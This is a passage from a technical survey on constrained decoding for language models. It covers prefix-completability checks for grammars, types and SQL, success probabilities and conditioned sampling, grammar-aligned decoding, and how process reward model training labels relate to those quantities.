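Collura and colleagues prove that if the computed distance from the empty output is within the token limit, the decoder returns a valid output. Each computed distance comes with a completion. At every step, the decoder considers the first token of that completion, even when the generator gives it a low probability, so at least one candidate always has a known way to finish in time. However, the computed distance is only an upper bound, because a shorter completion may lie outside the range of stacks that the program examined.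 The check is therefore sound for the given limit but may be incomplete, since it could reject a partial output that can still be completed in time.

On 100 JSON tasks with a limit of 120 tokens, the decoder produced valid JSON every time with each of three language models. Five other constrained decoders did so 88% to 96% of the time. Collura and colleagues attribute the failures to decoders that keep opening nested structures and have no signal to start closing them. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens helped these decoders match the required JSON format little or not at all. The preparation took about 0.3 seconds for an average JSON grammar, but 3 hours and 40 minutes for a grammar of the database language SQL that allows up to three nested queries. Every SQL query parsed, but only 52% to 63% returned the right answer, depending on the model. The checker can enforce only what is in the constraint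 set, which here contained the SQL grammar and nothing about the question.

Context-free grammars can't express some constraints, and computing distances in advance may then be impractical. Zhang (2026), in *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing*, considers programs that translate sentences into graphs of their meaning. Such a graph may refer to a concept that appears only later, so the output can't end until that concept is in place. Zhang's decoder always keeps one complete valid ending. When the generator ranks a different token above the next one in that ending, the decoder tries to construct a new ending that starts with the higher-ranked token, and checks it by running the automaton to the end. If this succeeds, the new ending replaces the old one. Otherwise, the decoder writes the next token of the old one.

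With a limit of 68 tokens, ordinary masking of invalid tokens produced valid graphs for 93.5% of 1,132 test inputs, and Zhang's decoder did so for all of them. Zhang also withheld 75% of the new endings to simulate a search that often fails. The decoder with an ending in reserve still completed all 1,132 inputs, while one that needed a new ending at every step completed only 344. An incomplete search can therefore still guarantee a valid output, as long as the decoder keeps the last completion it verified.

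### Types

A program that follows the grammar of its language may still fail to compile. Mündler and colleagues found that when several language models wrote code in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type checks, only 6% of the compilation errors were syntax errors. The other 94% were type errors, such as using a number where a function expects a string. Whether an expression has the right type depends on what the program has declared earlier, and a context-free grammar can't track those declarations.

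Completability is also harder to decide for types, because more code can change the type of an unfinished expression. Suppose `num` is a number and the program so far ends in `parseInt(num`. `parseInt` requires a string, so an ordinary type checker would report an error if the bracket closed here. But the prefix is completable, since adding `.toString()` turns the number into a string. Similarly, if the program has declared a number `x` and a string `xy`, an expression that so far consists of `x` could turn out to be either variable.

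Mündler and colleagues treat this as a graph search. Each node is a type, and each edge is an operation, such as a function call, that turns a value of one type into a value of another. The checker works out which types the unfinished expression could have, then searches for a path from one of them to the required type. Any path it finds gives a completion, so a verdict that the expression can be completed is sound.

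The search might never end, because functions can return functions that return more functions, without limit. The checker therefore skips very complex types, which makes it incomplete. Mündler and colleagues argue that programmers rarely need the types it skips. In their tests on writing and translating code, with models of 2 to 34 billion parameters, the method more than halved compilation errors and raised the number of functionally correct programs by 3.5% to 5.5%. Soundness doesn't guarantee a working program, since a generator can reach its token limit before finishing it.

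### Programs with a required property

ChopChop, a system by Nagy and colleagues, handles a wider range of constraints by turning the question about text into one about programs. Compilers convert program text into a syntax tree, which records, for instance, that an expression is a sum of two parts. The texts that begin with a given prefix correspond to a set of possible trees, and the prefix is completable exactly when at least one of these trees has the required property. Researchers in program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from specifications, call deciding whether such a tree exists the realizability problem.

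The earlier example of a sum of odd integers with an even total shows how ChopChop decides whether a prefix can be completed. For the prefix `1+2`, it first lists the possible readings of the last number, which is either a complete 2 or has more digits to come. It then builds the set of trees that each reading allows. The set is infinite because the sum can go on, but its structure repeats (a sum is an integer, or a shorter sum plus an integer), so a finite description that refers back to itself can represent it. Next, user-written functions called pruners remove the trees that break the rules. One removes trees that contain even integers, and another removes trees with an odd total. Finally, ChopChop checks whether any tree is left. Here the tree for `1+21` is among those left, so the prefix is completable.

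Whether the verdict is exact depends on the pruners. Nagy and colleagues tested one set of pruners that requires the output to be equivalent to a given program. No algorithm can decide program equivalence in general, so they counted a program as equivalent only if a fixed list of rewriting rules, such as replacing x + y with y + x, produced it within a set budget. The checker is sound and complete for that narrower constraint.

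For TypeScript, they note that no checker of this kind can be both sound and complete. Their pruner keeps every well-typed program but may also keep some ill-typed ones, so it is complete but unsound. The checker of Mündler and colleagues is sound but incomplete, since it never accepts a prefix that cannot be completed but may reject one that can.

Nagy and colleagues compared the two on 72 TypeScript tasks with three models and five sampling temperatures, a total of 1,080 runs for each method:

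| Method | Runs that produced compiling code |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 781 |
| Grammar of a small part of TypeScript | 651 |
| ChopChop, with types, for the same part | 932 |
| Mündler and colleagues' checker | 1,035 |

The grammar did worse than no constraint because it covered only part of TypeScript and so blocked valid programs that the models would otherwise have written. Nagy and colleagues similarly attribute the lead of Mündler and colleagues' checker to its support for a larger part of the language. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether it is better to err towards accepting or rejecting.

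Even though ChopChop's checker was exact (sound and complete) for the equivalence tasks, a run could still use up its tokens or its 150 seconds before the program was finished. When the prompt asked the models to mark off their code, ChopChop produced an equivalent program in 124 of 150 runs on these tasks, compared with 26 without constraints.

A generator can get stuck even when its prefix is completable. In one TypeScript example, a model declared a variable as constant, then wrote a loop that needed to reduce it. An exact oracle would accept the declaration, because many valid programs contain it. ChopChop would block the later assignment, which the type rules forbid, but by then the loop already depends on it. Nagy and colleagues report that models typically fail to recover in such cases and may fill the rest of the output with blank space or comments.

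### Where exact verdicts become impossible

For some constraints, an algorithm can check any complete output, but no algorithm can decide completability. Suppose a valid output consists of a computer program, a separator and a number n, and the program must halt within n steps. A verifier can check a complete output by running the program for n steps. But a prefix that ends at the separator is completable exactly when the program eventually halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program. Nagy and colleagues point out that realizability is also undecidable in general, even when an algorithm can decide whether any given tree has the required property.

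A length limit makes completability decidable whenever complete outputs can be checked, since only finitely many continuations fit. The decision can still be slow, as in the NP-hard knapsack task.

A decoder that passes these questions to a general-purpose solver needs a rule for when the solver times out. *AGDecode* (2026), which translates the question into logical clauses, describes two. In conservative mode, the decoder rejects the prefix, which preserves soundness but may block valid programs. In speculative mode, it accepts the prefix and checks again later, so it may continue generating from a prefix that cannot be completed.

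A common shortcut is to test only whether the partial output has already broken a rule. *PICARD* (Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau, 2021), an early system for SQL, parses the query as the model writes it and rejects inadmissible tokens. According to *N-Best Hypotheses Reranking for Text-To-SQL Systems* (2022), PICARD limits the work by checking only the model's most probable next tokens and by adding only simple database tests to the grammar check, such as whether a table named in the query exists. A partial query that names a missing table can't be completed correctly, but passing the test doesn't prove that a query can be.

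The shortcut is attractive partly because existing tools can't judge prefixes. *Generative Compilation* (2026) notes that developers of constrained decoders often have to reimplement a programming language's rules to do this. It proposes turning the partial program into a complete one, running the ordinary compiler on it and passing any errors back to the model. In its Rust example, the compiler's error reflects a mistake already in the partial program.

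If a broken rule can never be repaired, a test of this kind is complete, because it rejects only dead ends. It is also sound if every prefix that has broken no rule can still be finished. This is true of brackets without a length limit, since the generator can always close whatever is open. The test is unsound in the earlier knapsack example. The prefix `10` breaks no rule, because the total is still far below the target, but it is a dead end.

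## How does a yes-or-no verdict relate to a probability of success?

A verdict of 1 leaves open how likely the generator is to write a valid continuation. The success probability v(s), also called the value of the prefix s, measures this. It is the chance that the generator, continuing from s, ends in the constraint set A:

v(s) = the sum of p(s′ | s) over all s′ for which ss′ is in A.

Here p(s′ | s) is the probability that the generator continues s with s′ and stops there. A complete output has v = 1 if it is valid and v = 0 otherwise. A run that never stops counts as a failure.

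In the earlier example, a first bit of 0 required a one-in-a-million draw for the second bit. The oracle accepts both first bits, but v(1) = 1 and v(0) = 0.000001.

### The maximum and the average

A sum of probabilities is positive exactly when at least one of them is positive. So for any prefix s that the generator can reach, v(s) > 0 exactly when the generator can produce some valid continuation of s, which is the definition of generator-relative completability. An oracle defined by A alone can return 1 even when v(s) = 0, as it does in the parity task.

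If each complete output gets a reward of 1 when it is in A and 0 otherwise, the generator-relative verdict on s is the highest reward among the continuations that the generator can produce, and v(s) is their average reward, weighted by probability. The maximum over all continuations, including those the generator cannot produce, is the verdict of the oracle V. Rohatgi and colleagues use the average and point out that the usual optimal value function in reinforcement learning is the maximum. The average describes the generator's actual behavior, whereas the maximum is the right measure for a generator that always picks the best next token.

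The two quantities also change differently as the text grows. A single completable extension makes a prefix completable, but the success probability of an unfinished prefix is the expected success probability of the next one:

v(s) = the sum of p(t | s) × v(st) over all tokens t.

In a task from Botta and colleagues, the generator flips a fair coin for each bit, and a string is valid if it contains at least one 0. With three bits, every string except 111 is valid, so v is 7/8 at the start. After a first bit of 1, v is 3/4, the average of v(10) = 1 and v(11) = 1/2.

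The average of v therefore stays constant while the generator writes, although v changes in individual runs. In a run that produces 110, it goes from 7/8 to 3/4, then to 1/2, then to 1. A run can recover from a low value, but not from 0, because every extension of a dead end is a dead end. A value of 1 is also permanent, because an average of numbers no larger than 1 can equal 1 only if all of them do. A positive verdict is permanent only when v is 1. For example, the oracle accepts 11, but half the time the next bit makes the string invalid.

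### One valid output or a faithful sample

Botta and colleagues note that producing one valid string is easier than sampling valid strings with the right relative frequencies. For a proof or a program, one good output is usually enough. A procedure then needs only the generator-relative verdict, provided that outputs have a length limit.

Other uses depend on the frequencies. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of generating random numbers and generating test cases for a program. The natural target is the conditioned distribution, which is the generator's own distribution restricted to valid outputs and rescaled to sum to one. Under this distribution, a valid output y has probability p(y)/v(ε), where ε is the empty prefix. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) points out that only conditioning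 preserves the relative probabilities of all the events that satisfy the constraint.

Ordinary rejection sampling draws from exactly this distribution, because discarding invalid outputs doesn't change the relative probabilities of the valid ones. But it needs 1/v(ε) attempts on average to produce a valid output.

Tokenwise rejection sampling is faster but draws from a different distribution, which Botta and colleagues prove in their Proposition 2 using the example of strings that contain a 0. For three bits, each of the seven valid strings should have probability 1/7. The oracle accepts every prefix of one or two bits, because a 0 can still follow, so the first two bits are fair coin flips. After 11, the oracle rejects a 1 and the procedure redraws until it gets a 0, so 110 gets the full 1/4 probability of reaching 11. Each of the other six valid strings gets 1/8.

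In effect, 110 receives all the probability of the invalid string 111. Conditioning would spread that probability over all seven valid strings, which requires the sampler to make a 1 less likely from the first bit onwards. The verdict doesn't indicate this adjustment, because both first bits are completable and so both get a yes.

The success probability does. From a prefix s, the sampler should choose token t with probability

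p(t | s) × v(st) / v(s).

These probabilities sum to one because v(s) is the average of the values v(st). The table compares the two methods on the three-bit task.

| Prefix including the new bit | v | Chance of the new bit, tokenwise rejection | Chance of the new bit, weighted by v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 4/7 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/7 |
| 10 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 11 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
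| 111 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the weights, the string 110 has probability 3/7 × 1/3 × 1 = 1/7. The strings 100 and 101 each have probability 3/7 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/7, and the four strings that start with 0 each have probability 4/7 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/7.

The same cancellation works for any generator and constraint. Each step's numerator contains the v that the next step divides by, so the product for a complete output y reduces to p(y) × v(y) / v(ε). *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) calls v the survival probability. It proves the formula for a single token and identifies it as a discrete form of Doob's h-transform, a standard way to condition a random process on a future event.

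A sampler can apply the weights by drawing a token from the generator and keeping it with probability proportional to v(st). Rohatgi and colleagues show that this method is exact and its running time grows roughly with the output length times the largest factor by which conditioning raises the probability of any one token. With fair coin flips that factor is at most 2, so exact sampling takes time roughly proportional to the length, even if only one string in 2^D is valid.

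Masking, which blocks rejected tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest, gives the same distribution as tokenwise rejection sampling with the same verifier. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that a masked step matches the conditioned distribution exactly when v is the same for every token the mask allows.

Proposition 2 proves that a bias exists, but not that it is large. In its example, the probability of the string 110 is too high by 1/4 − 1/7, or about 11 percentage points. With 20 bits, the excess for the corresponding string is less than one in a million. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapts an example from Park and colleagues in which the bias is far larger. The valid strings are 00000 and all 16 five-bit strings that start with 1, and the generator again flips a fair coin for each bit. Masking allows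 either first bit and, after a 0, forces the rest, so 00000 comes out half the time, although its conditioned probability is only 1/17.

### Existence and counting

If the generator makes all continuations equally likely, v(s) is the fraction of them that are valid. Computing v(s) then requires counting the valid continuations, while the verdict requires only knowing whether any exist. For some constraints, the count is hard to compute even though the verdict is easy.

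Formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF) are a standard case. A DNF formula is a list of conditions that each fix the values of certain bits, and a string satisfies the formula if it meets at least one condition. Suppose a three-bit string is valid if its first two bits are both 1 or its last two bits are both 1. The prefix 10 cannot be completed because it contradicts both conditions, but the prefix 0 can, since it contradicts only the first. If no condition contradicts itself, one pass through the list is enough to decide whether any given prefix can be completed.

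Counting is harder because the conditions overlap. Each condition above holds for two strings, but 111 meets both, so there are three valid strings instead of four and v(ε) = 3/8. Correcting for overlaps is simple with two conditions, but the textbook correction for n conditions has up to 2ⁿ − 1 terms.

No known method avoids this kind of growth in general, because an efficient exact count for DNF formulas would also provide one for formulas in conjunctive normal form (CNF). A CNF formula is a list of clauses that must all hold, where each clause requires at least one of several bits to have a given value. Violating a clause fixes every bit it mentions, so the strings that fail a CNF formula are exactly the strings that satisfy a certain DNF formula. With m bits, the number of solutions of the CNF formula is therefore 2^m minus the number of solutions of that DNF formula. Counting the solutions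 of a CNF formula is #P-complete, which means that it is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

It would also show whether the CNF formula has a solution, since the CNF formula has none exactly when every string satisfies the DNF formula. So for DNF constraints, one pass decides whether v is above 0, but deciding whether v equals 1 is as hard as an NP-complete problem.

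These results concern exact values. Rohatgi and colleagues observe that v is sometimes tractable to approximate even when it is intractable to compute exactly. For DNF formulas, for example, Richard Karp and Michael Luby showed in 1983 that random sampling can estimate the number of satisfying assignments to within any chosen relative error in polynomial time.

The same gap appears for context-free grammars, where a parser can decide completability exactly. Nie and colleagues prove that computing v is #P-hard for these grammars in general, even with a uniform generator, because v could be used to count the strings of a given length that the grammar can produce.

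The generator can be the source of the difficulty even if the constraint is trivial. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, construct a generator that writes m random bits and then checks them against a CNF formula. If the bits satisfy the formula, the output ends there. Otherwise the generator writes one more token before stopping. The constraint is that the output must end right after the m bits. Three questions about the empty prefix then differ sharply in difficulty:

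- An oracle defined by the constraint alone has only to count tokens.
- Generator-relative completability depends on whether the formula has a solution, which is NP-hard to decide.
- The success probability is the fraction of bit strings that satisfy the formula, which is #P-hard to compute.

Yet each of this generator's next-token probabilities is easy to calculate, so being able to compute a model's probabilities quickly does not guarantee that v can be computed quickly.

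Pachet and Roy also describe an easier case, in which a finite automaton expresses the constraint and the generator has bounded memory. A program can then compute v by working backwards from the end. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, show that this calculation closely resembles the backward marking that gives the verdict. The program adds up the probabilities of the continuations that reach acceptance, instead of marking the states that can still reach it. This method cannot compute v exactly for language models, because their next-token probabilities can depend on every earlier token.

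### Grammar-aligned decoding

Park and colleagues use the term "grammar-aligned decoding" for sampling from the conditioned distribution when the constraint is a grammar. They call v the "expected future grammaticality" and describe masking as a binary approximation to it, which replaces every positive value with 1.

Their demonstration uses Mixtral-8x7B and the five-bit grammar above. When they prompted the model for a binary string ending in 1, about 90% of its outputs did. Once masking restricted it to the grammar, only 30% did. The model gave both first bits about the same probability, and after a 0 the mask allowed only 00000, which the model would hardly ever have generated without the mask.

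Their correction, ASAp, starts as masking and improves with each sample. It keeps an upper bound on v for every prefix, initially 1 if the prefix is completable. After each output, it uses the probability the mask removed at each step to lower the bounds along that path, since v for a prefix is the average of v over the possible next tokens. In the coin-flip version of the example, a single sample of 00000 lowers the bound for the prefix 0 to its exact value, 1/16, because the mask removed half the probability at each of the last four steps. The next sample then begins with 0 with the correct probability, 1/17.

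Park and colleagues prove that the bounds converge to v, but real grammars have far more paths to explore. They drew 2,000 samples with Mistral-7B on each of 36 tasks, and on some tasks the distribution had barely improved by the end. Masking and ASAp solved nearly the same set of programming problems. On a problem about combining names, ASAp produced 1,588 correct programs and masking produced 12. Masking did better on a problem that asked for initials, with 363 correct programs to ASAp's 69. Park and colleagues explain that ASAp converged slowly there, while masking's bias happened to favour the most likely output. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports that ASAp can take thousands of samples before it starts to converge.

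That paper instead uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which refines a sample step by step towards the target distribution. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) samples exactly from the conditioned distribution. Like ordinary rejection sampling, it rejects whole outputs, but it also excludes invalid prefixes it has already found. Both methods need extra computation during generation. In a small efficiency comparison by Özgü and colleagues, the adaptive rejection sampler still discarded 44% to 62% of its attempts.

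Özgü and colleagues train a small model before generation, using 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar. It predicts whether the finished output will parse, based on the states of the parser and lexer and the candidate token. The decoder then multiplies the masked probabilities by these predictions. On 14 grammars for small programs, a simple logistic regression brought the distribution at least as close to the target as masking did in 12 cases. It took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. On four database queries, it did better than masking on three and worse on the fourth. The predictions can't be exact, because the small model treats all prefixes with the same parser and lexer states alike, though a language model may continue them differently.

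Dang and colleagues approximate the language model with a hidden Markov model, a simpler model with a bounded memory, so that the backward calculation becomes possible. They use the result to guide the parallel outputs of sequential Monte Carlo. Their experiments on 500 database questions separate the contribution of a better verdict from that of a probability:

| Guidance | Accuracy, 1 output | Accuracy, 4 in parallel | Accuracy, 8 in parallel |
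|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict that ignores the token limit | 59.8% | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Verdict that respects the token limit | 59.0% | 66.8% | 69.0% |
| Estimated probability of success | 56.2% | 67.9% | 69.1% |

With eight outputs generated in parallel, almost all of the gain came from making the verdict account for the token limit. Using the probability helped with four parallel outputs and hurt with a single output. In a separate test on function calls, using the probability made generation 3 to 10 times slower than unconstrained generation, while either kind of verdict added 10% or less to generation time.

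The size of the bias depends heavily on the generator and the grammar. Nie and colleagues measure it by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outputs in common. When the language model Qwen3-8B generated strings of nested brackets up to length 16, the distance between the distribution produced by masking and the conditioned distribution was 0.996. For small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid outputs, the distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68.

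With a toy generator on the same bracket language, the distance was 0.418. Masking produced strings averaging 5.85 characters, compared with 2.77 under the conditioned distribution. Using exact values of v reduced the distance to 0.014, and the remainder was sampling noise. A correction that looks only one token further ahead needs less computation. It reduced the distance to 0.359 but increased it on several JSON formats. One more step of lookahead can be misleading when a single later choice determines almost everything that follows.

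Output can closely follow the conditioned distribution and still be poor. In the bracket experiment with Qwen3-8B, the unconstrained model produced a valid string only about once in ten million attempts, and the relative probabilities it assigns to such rare strings may not be worth preserving. *GrammarRL* also finds little benefit from faithful sampling on two tasks that need only one good answer. A single greedy pass of a model trained with reinforcement learning outscored several methods that draw ten samples to approximate the conditioned distribution. The comparison somewhat favours the trained model, because its training used a signal that the other methods received only during generation. But on one of the tasks, sequential Monte Carlo also scored below ordinary greedy decoding, at 0.236 against 0.339.

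### When greedy search fails

Greedy search takes the highest-scoring token at each step. If the score is the exact maximum reward still reachable, greedy search always finds a best output, because some next token always preserves that maximum. If the score is the exact average instead, the search can end with an output far worse than the best.

Rohatgi and colleagues construct an example of this failure with graded rewards. In the version with ten bits, the generator flips a fair coin for each bit, and the rewards are:

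| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Starts with 0 and ends with five 0s | 1 |
| Starts with 1 | 1/16 |
| Any other | 0 |

After a first bit of 0, the generator gets the full reward of 1 only if the last five bits are all 0, so the average reward is 1/32. After a first bit of 1, the reward is always 1/16. Greedy search on the average therefore chooses a first bit of 1 and gets 1/16. Greedy search on the maximum compares a reward of 1 with a reward of 1/16, chooses a first bit of 0, and eventually gets the full reward.

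Keeping several candidates doesn't necessarily help. Beam search extends a fixed number of prefixes and keeps the best-scoring ones. At the fifth bit, 16 prefixes start with 1, and each scores higher than any prefix that starts with 0. A beam of up to 16 prefixes therefore drops every prefix that could still lead to the full reward.

Sampling does better here. Suppose each output is drawn with probability proportional to its probability under the generator times its reward. A third of the samples then start with 0 and earn the full reward. The expected reward is 0.375, six times what greedy search on the average obtains. Rohatgi and colleagues add that beam search does better in other instances.

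This failure can't occur if every reward is 0 or 1. Since v(s) is an average of the values v(st), at least one next token has a v no lower than the current one. Greedy search that starts from a positive v therefore never reaches 0, and a complete output with a positive v is valid. In the ten-bit example, if only outputs with the full reward count as valid, v(0) is still 1/32 but v(1) is 0, so greedy search correctly picks 0 first. The failure requires graded rewards, because then a certain but mediocre reward can have a higher average than a small chance of the full reward.

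Exact success probabilities are therefore as safe a guide as exact generator-relative verdicts when the task is to produce one valid output. They are also more natural to learn. Rohatgi and colleagues note that a model can learn the average directly from rollouts but not the maximum, because the best continuation may be one that the generator almost never samples.

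## What do the training labels of process reward models measure?

Exact success probabilities are usually out of reach, so a process reward model (PRM) has to learn from labelled examples. Each example is a prefix of a solution, and its label comes from a person, a program or another language model. What the PRM ends up estimating depends on what those labels record. Four properties of a prefix are easy to confuse here:

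- Every step so far is correct.
- The prefix is completable.
- The generator is likely to succeed from the prefix.
- The latest step made success more likely.

### One solution under four labels

Take the problem of adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 20 that are not multiples of 5. The constraint set A contains every output whose final answer is 160. Suppose a generator writes this solution:

1. The numbers from 1 to 20 add up to 210.
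2. 210 is an even number.
3. The multiples of 5 are 5, 10 and 15, which add up to 30.
4. That list left out 20, so the multiples of 5 add up to 50.
5. The answer is 210 − 50 = 160.

Step 2 is true but useless, and step 4 corrects the mistake in step 3.

Suppose the generator lists the multiples correctly half of the time. When it leaves out 20, it corrects the omission a third of the time and otherwise fails. Once it has the total of 50, it reaches 160 in 90% of runs. The success probability v is then 0.9 after step 4 and 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.3 after step 3. After both step 1 and step 2, it is 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

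| Prefix ends with | Every step correct? | Completable? | Success probability | Did the last step raise it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2, true but useless | Yes | Yes | 0.6 | No |
| Step 3, wrong | No | Yes | 0.3 | No |
| Step 4, the correction | No | Yes | 0.9 | Yes |

If "likely to succeed" means a probability above one half, no two of the four properties agree on all three prefixes.

The first property is also completability, but for a stricter constraint set. Let A′ contain only the solutions that reach 160 without a wrong step. A prefix with a wrong step cannot be completed to a solution in A′, but any other prefix can be if there is enough room left, because a correct solution can follow any collection of true statements. Whether a corrected mistake should count against a prefix therefore depends on which finished outputs are acceptable.

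### Labels from people

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first large comparison of these kinds of training signal. Annotators read a language model's solutions to grade-school word problems and marked the first step with a major mistake. All steps before it were labelled "correct", and that step and all later ones were labelled "incorrect". After cleaning, the dataset had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. The labels measure the first property, and they stay negative after the first major mistake, just as every continuation of a dead end is also a dead end.

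The instructions also included a limited test of completability. A step was a major mistake if its information was incorrect, or if the correct solution could no longer be reached "without undoing that step". The second condition amounts to asking whether the prefix can be completed without retracting anything.

Uesato and colleagues also trained an outcome reward model to predict after every step whether the finished solution would have the right answer. A finished solution is one rollout from each of its prefixes, so the label at prefix s is positive with probability v(s), the chance of success from s. A model fitted to such labels therefore estimates v(s). Surprisingly, the model's predictions agreed better with the human step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on.

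The two reward models performed similarly when used to choose among 96 solutions per problem. The final answer was wrong on 14.8% of problems with the model trained on outcome labels and 14.1% with the model trained on step labels. Among chosen solutions with the right answer, 4.4% and 3.5% respectively contained a reasoning error, a difference well within the disagreement between annotators. On easy problems, a generator probably succeeds from most correct prefixes and fails from most wrong ones, which would make a prefix's correctness hard to distinguish from the generator's success. Uesato and colleagues warn that the agreement may be specific to their dataset.

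*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) used the harder, competition-style problems of the MATH dataset. Its dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. A generator based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions. The researchers mostly picked ones that ended in a wrong answer but that their best PRM so far had rated highly, because labels on these would improve the PRM most. As a result, only about 14% of the solutions reach the correct answer, although 73% of the steps are correct.

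PRM800K has three labels. A step is neutral if it is appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to check, and positive if it also makes progress towards the solution. Everything else is negative. In the example, step 2 is neutral at best and step 3 is negative. Step 4 gets no label, because labellers in the main phase of data collection stopped at the first negative step. In an earlier phase, labellers built solutions by choosing among candidate steps, and some of these solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made almost no progress.

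The labels separate truth from progress, but Lightman and colleagues hardly used the distinction. They counted neutral steps as positive and multiplied a solution's step scores to estimate the probability that every step is correct. Using this estimate to choose the best of 1,860 solutions per problem solved 78.2% of the 500 test problems. Counting neutral steps as negative solved 77.4%, or four fewer problems, which is too small a difference to show whether labels for progress help.

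Later schemes use different criteria. In *VersaPRM* (2025), a step that corrects an earlier mistake can earn the top label, "GOOD", while a true but redundant step gets "OK". Step 4 of the example would therefore rank at least as high as any other step. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates each step into the proof language Lean and labels it by whether Lean accepts it. A true step without a justification then counts as wrong. So does a sound step whose translation cites a library result in a form that Lean does not accept, as happens in one of the paper's examples.

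Usefulness is harder to judge by reading than correctness. *PRO-Step* (2026), which labels the steps of systems that search documents to answer questions, measured how well its labelling model agreed with stronger models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.82 for steps that give an answer and 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the labeller had to decide whether a step added useful new information. The 0.12 is a rough estimate because only a tenth of the steps compared were reasoning steps.

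### Labels from rollouts

Rollouts measure usefulness by experiment, without annotators. Math-Shepherd, which Peiyi Wang and colleagues released in December 2023, made them popular. It requires only problems with known answers. A program cuts a sampled solution after each step, and a language model, called the completer, writes N continuations from each cut. The program then compares their final answers with the known one.

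The rollouts can be turned into either of two labels. The hard label is 1 if at least one rollout reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. The soft label is the share of rollouts that reach it. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used both, with N = 8 rollouts per step.

Let v be the completer's success probability from the prefix. One rollout fails with probability 1 − v, and N independent rollouts all fail with probability (1 − v)^N. Hence

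P(hard label = 1) = 1 − (1 − v)^N.

For eight rollouts this gives:

| Success probability v | Chance that the hard label is 1 | Chance that the soft label is at least 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.15 | below 0.001 |
| 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.999 | 0.83 |

The prefix that ends with the mistake in step 3 has v = 0.3, so its hard label is almost always positive. If a correct opening step on a very hard problem leaves the completer with a 2% chance of success, the step's hard label is negative 85% of the time. A 95% chance of a positive label would take 149 rollouts.

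The hard label is thus a sampled test of generator-relative completability, with the completer as the generator. The test is one-sided because a successful rollout proves completability, but failed rollouts don't rule it out. As the number of rollouts grows, the hard label converges to the generator-relative verdict and the soft label converges to v.

If the completer has a tiny chance of success from nearly every prefix, enough rollouts would turn nearly every hard label into a 1, and the labels would carry almost no information. Hard labels are useful in practice partly because N, the number of rollouts, is small. With eight rollouts, the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1 when v, the completer's chance of success, is about 0.08, so the label is a noisy test of whether v is above or below that value.

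Soft labels are also noisy. They equal v on average, but with N = 8 and v = 0.3 their standard deviation is 0.16, about half of v.

Neither label measures whether the reasoning is correct. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a completer that guesses at random succeeds a quarter of the time, so even a nonsensical prefix gets a positive hard label with probability 0.90.

The labels also depend on the model that completes the prefix, not just on the prefix itself. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, had two models of similar size continue from the steps of the same 1,000 solutions and computed hard labels from each model's completions. The two sets of labels matched on only 79% of the steps, and less often in longer solutions.

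Correctness labels and success probabilities would rank prefixes the same way if every correct step raised v and every wrong step lowered it. Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, derive such a ranking for an ideal generator. They assume that correct steps usually follow correct steps and that success is more likely from a correct prefix than from a wrong one. In their proof, they also treat all correct prefixes of the same length as equally promising. Step 2 of the example is a counterexample because it is correct but leaves v unchanged, while other correct steps would have raised it. The ranking may still be a good approximation. When Li and Li trained a PRM to reproduce it instead of classifying each step separately, accuracy in choosing among a large model's solutions to MATH problems rose from 39.8% to 51.4%.

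### Why almost any reasoning can be completed

Every prefix in the worked example is completable. The same is true of any prefix that has not yet given its final answer, provided outputs have no length limit and the checker reads only the final answer. Let s be any such prefix, and let y be any correct solution. Then s, followed by a remark that the work so far is wrong, followed by y, is a valid output. The completability oracle therefore accepts s, whatever s contains. An oracle that accepts everything gives a generator no guidance, so tokenwise rejection sampling with it is ordinary sampling.

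The generator-relative notion doesn't help much, because a model that samples from its full distribution can still produce the retraction and the correct solution, even if it rarely does. Retractions are also not rare in current reasoning. In the solutions that Yang and colleagues analysed, words such as "rethink" and "reconsider" appeared an average of 2.5 times for grade-school problems and 12 times for problems from the AIME, a difficult American competition.

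Completability is informative for the bracket strings of Botta and colleagues because these have a fixed length and a strict format. For free-form reasoning, it is informative only if something prevents the continuation from starting over.

A length limit can make a prefix impossible to complete, but often only near the end. Suppose the limit is 4,000 tokens, and a retraction plus the shortest correct solution takes 100. Every unfinished prefix of up to 3,900 tokens is then completable. A longer prefix is completable only if the remaining steps fit in the remaining tokens. An early detour can rule out completion only if the limit is close to the length of the shortest solution.

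A fixed format can make a mistake anywhere in a solution permanent. If the checker grades every line, one false line makes the whole output fail, and no later remark can repair it. Uesato and colleagues' instructions impose such a condition on the annotators' judgement with their phrase about undoing a step.

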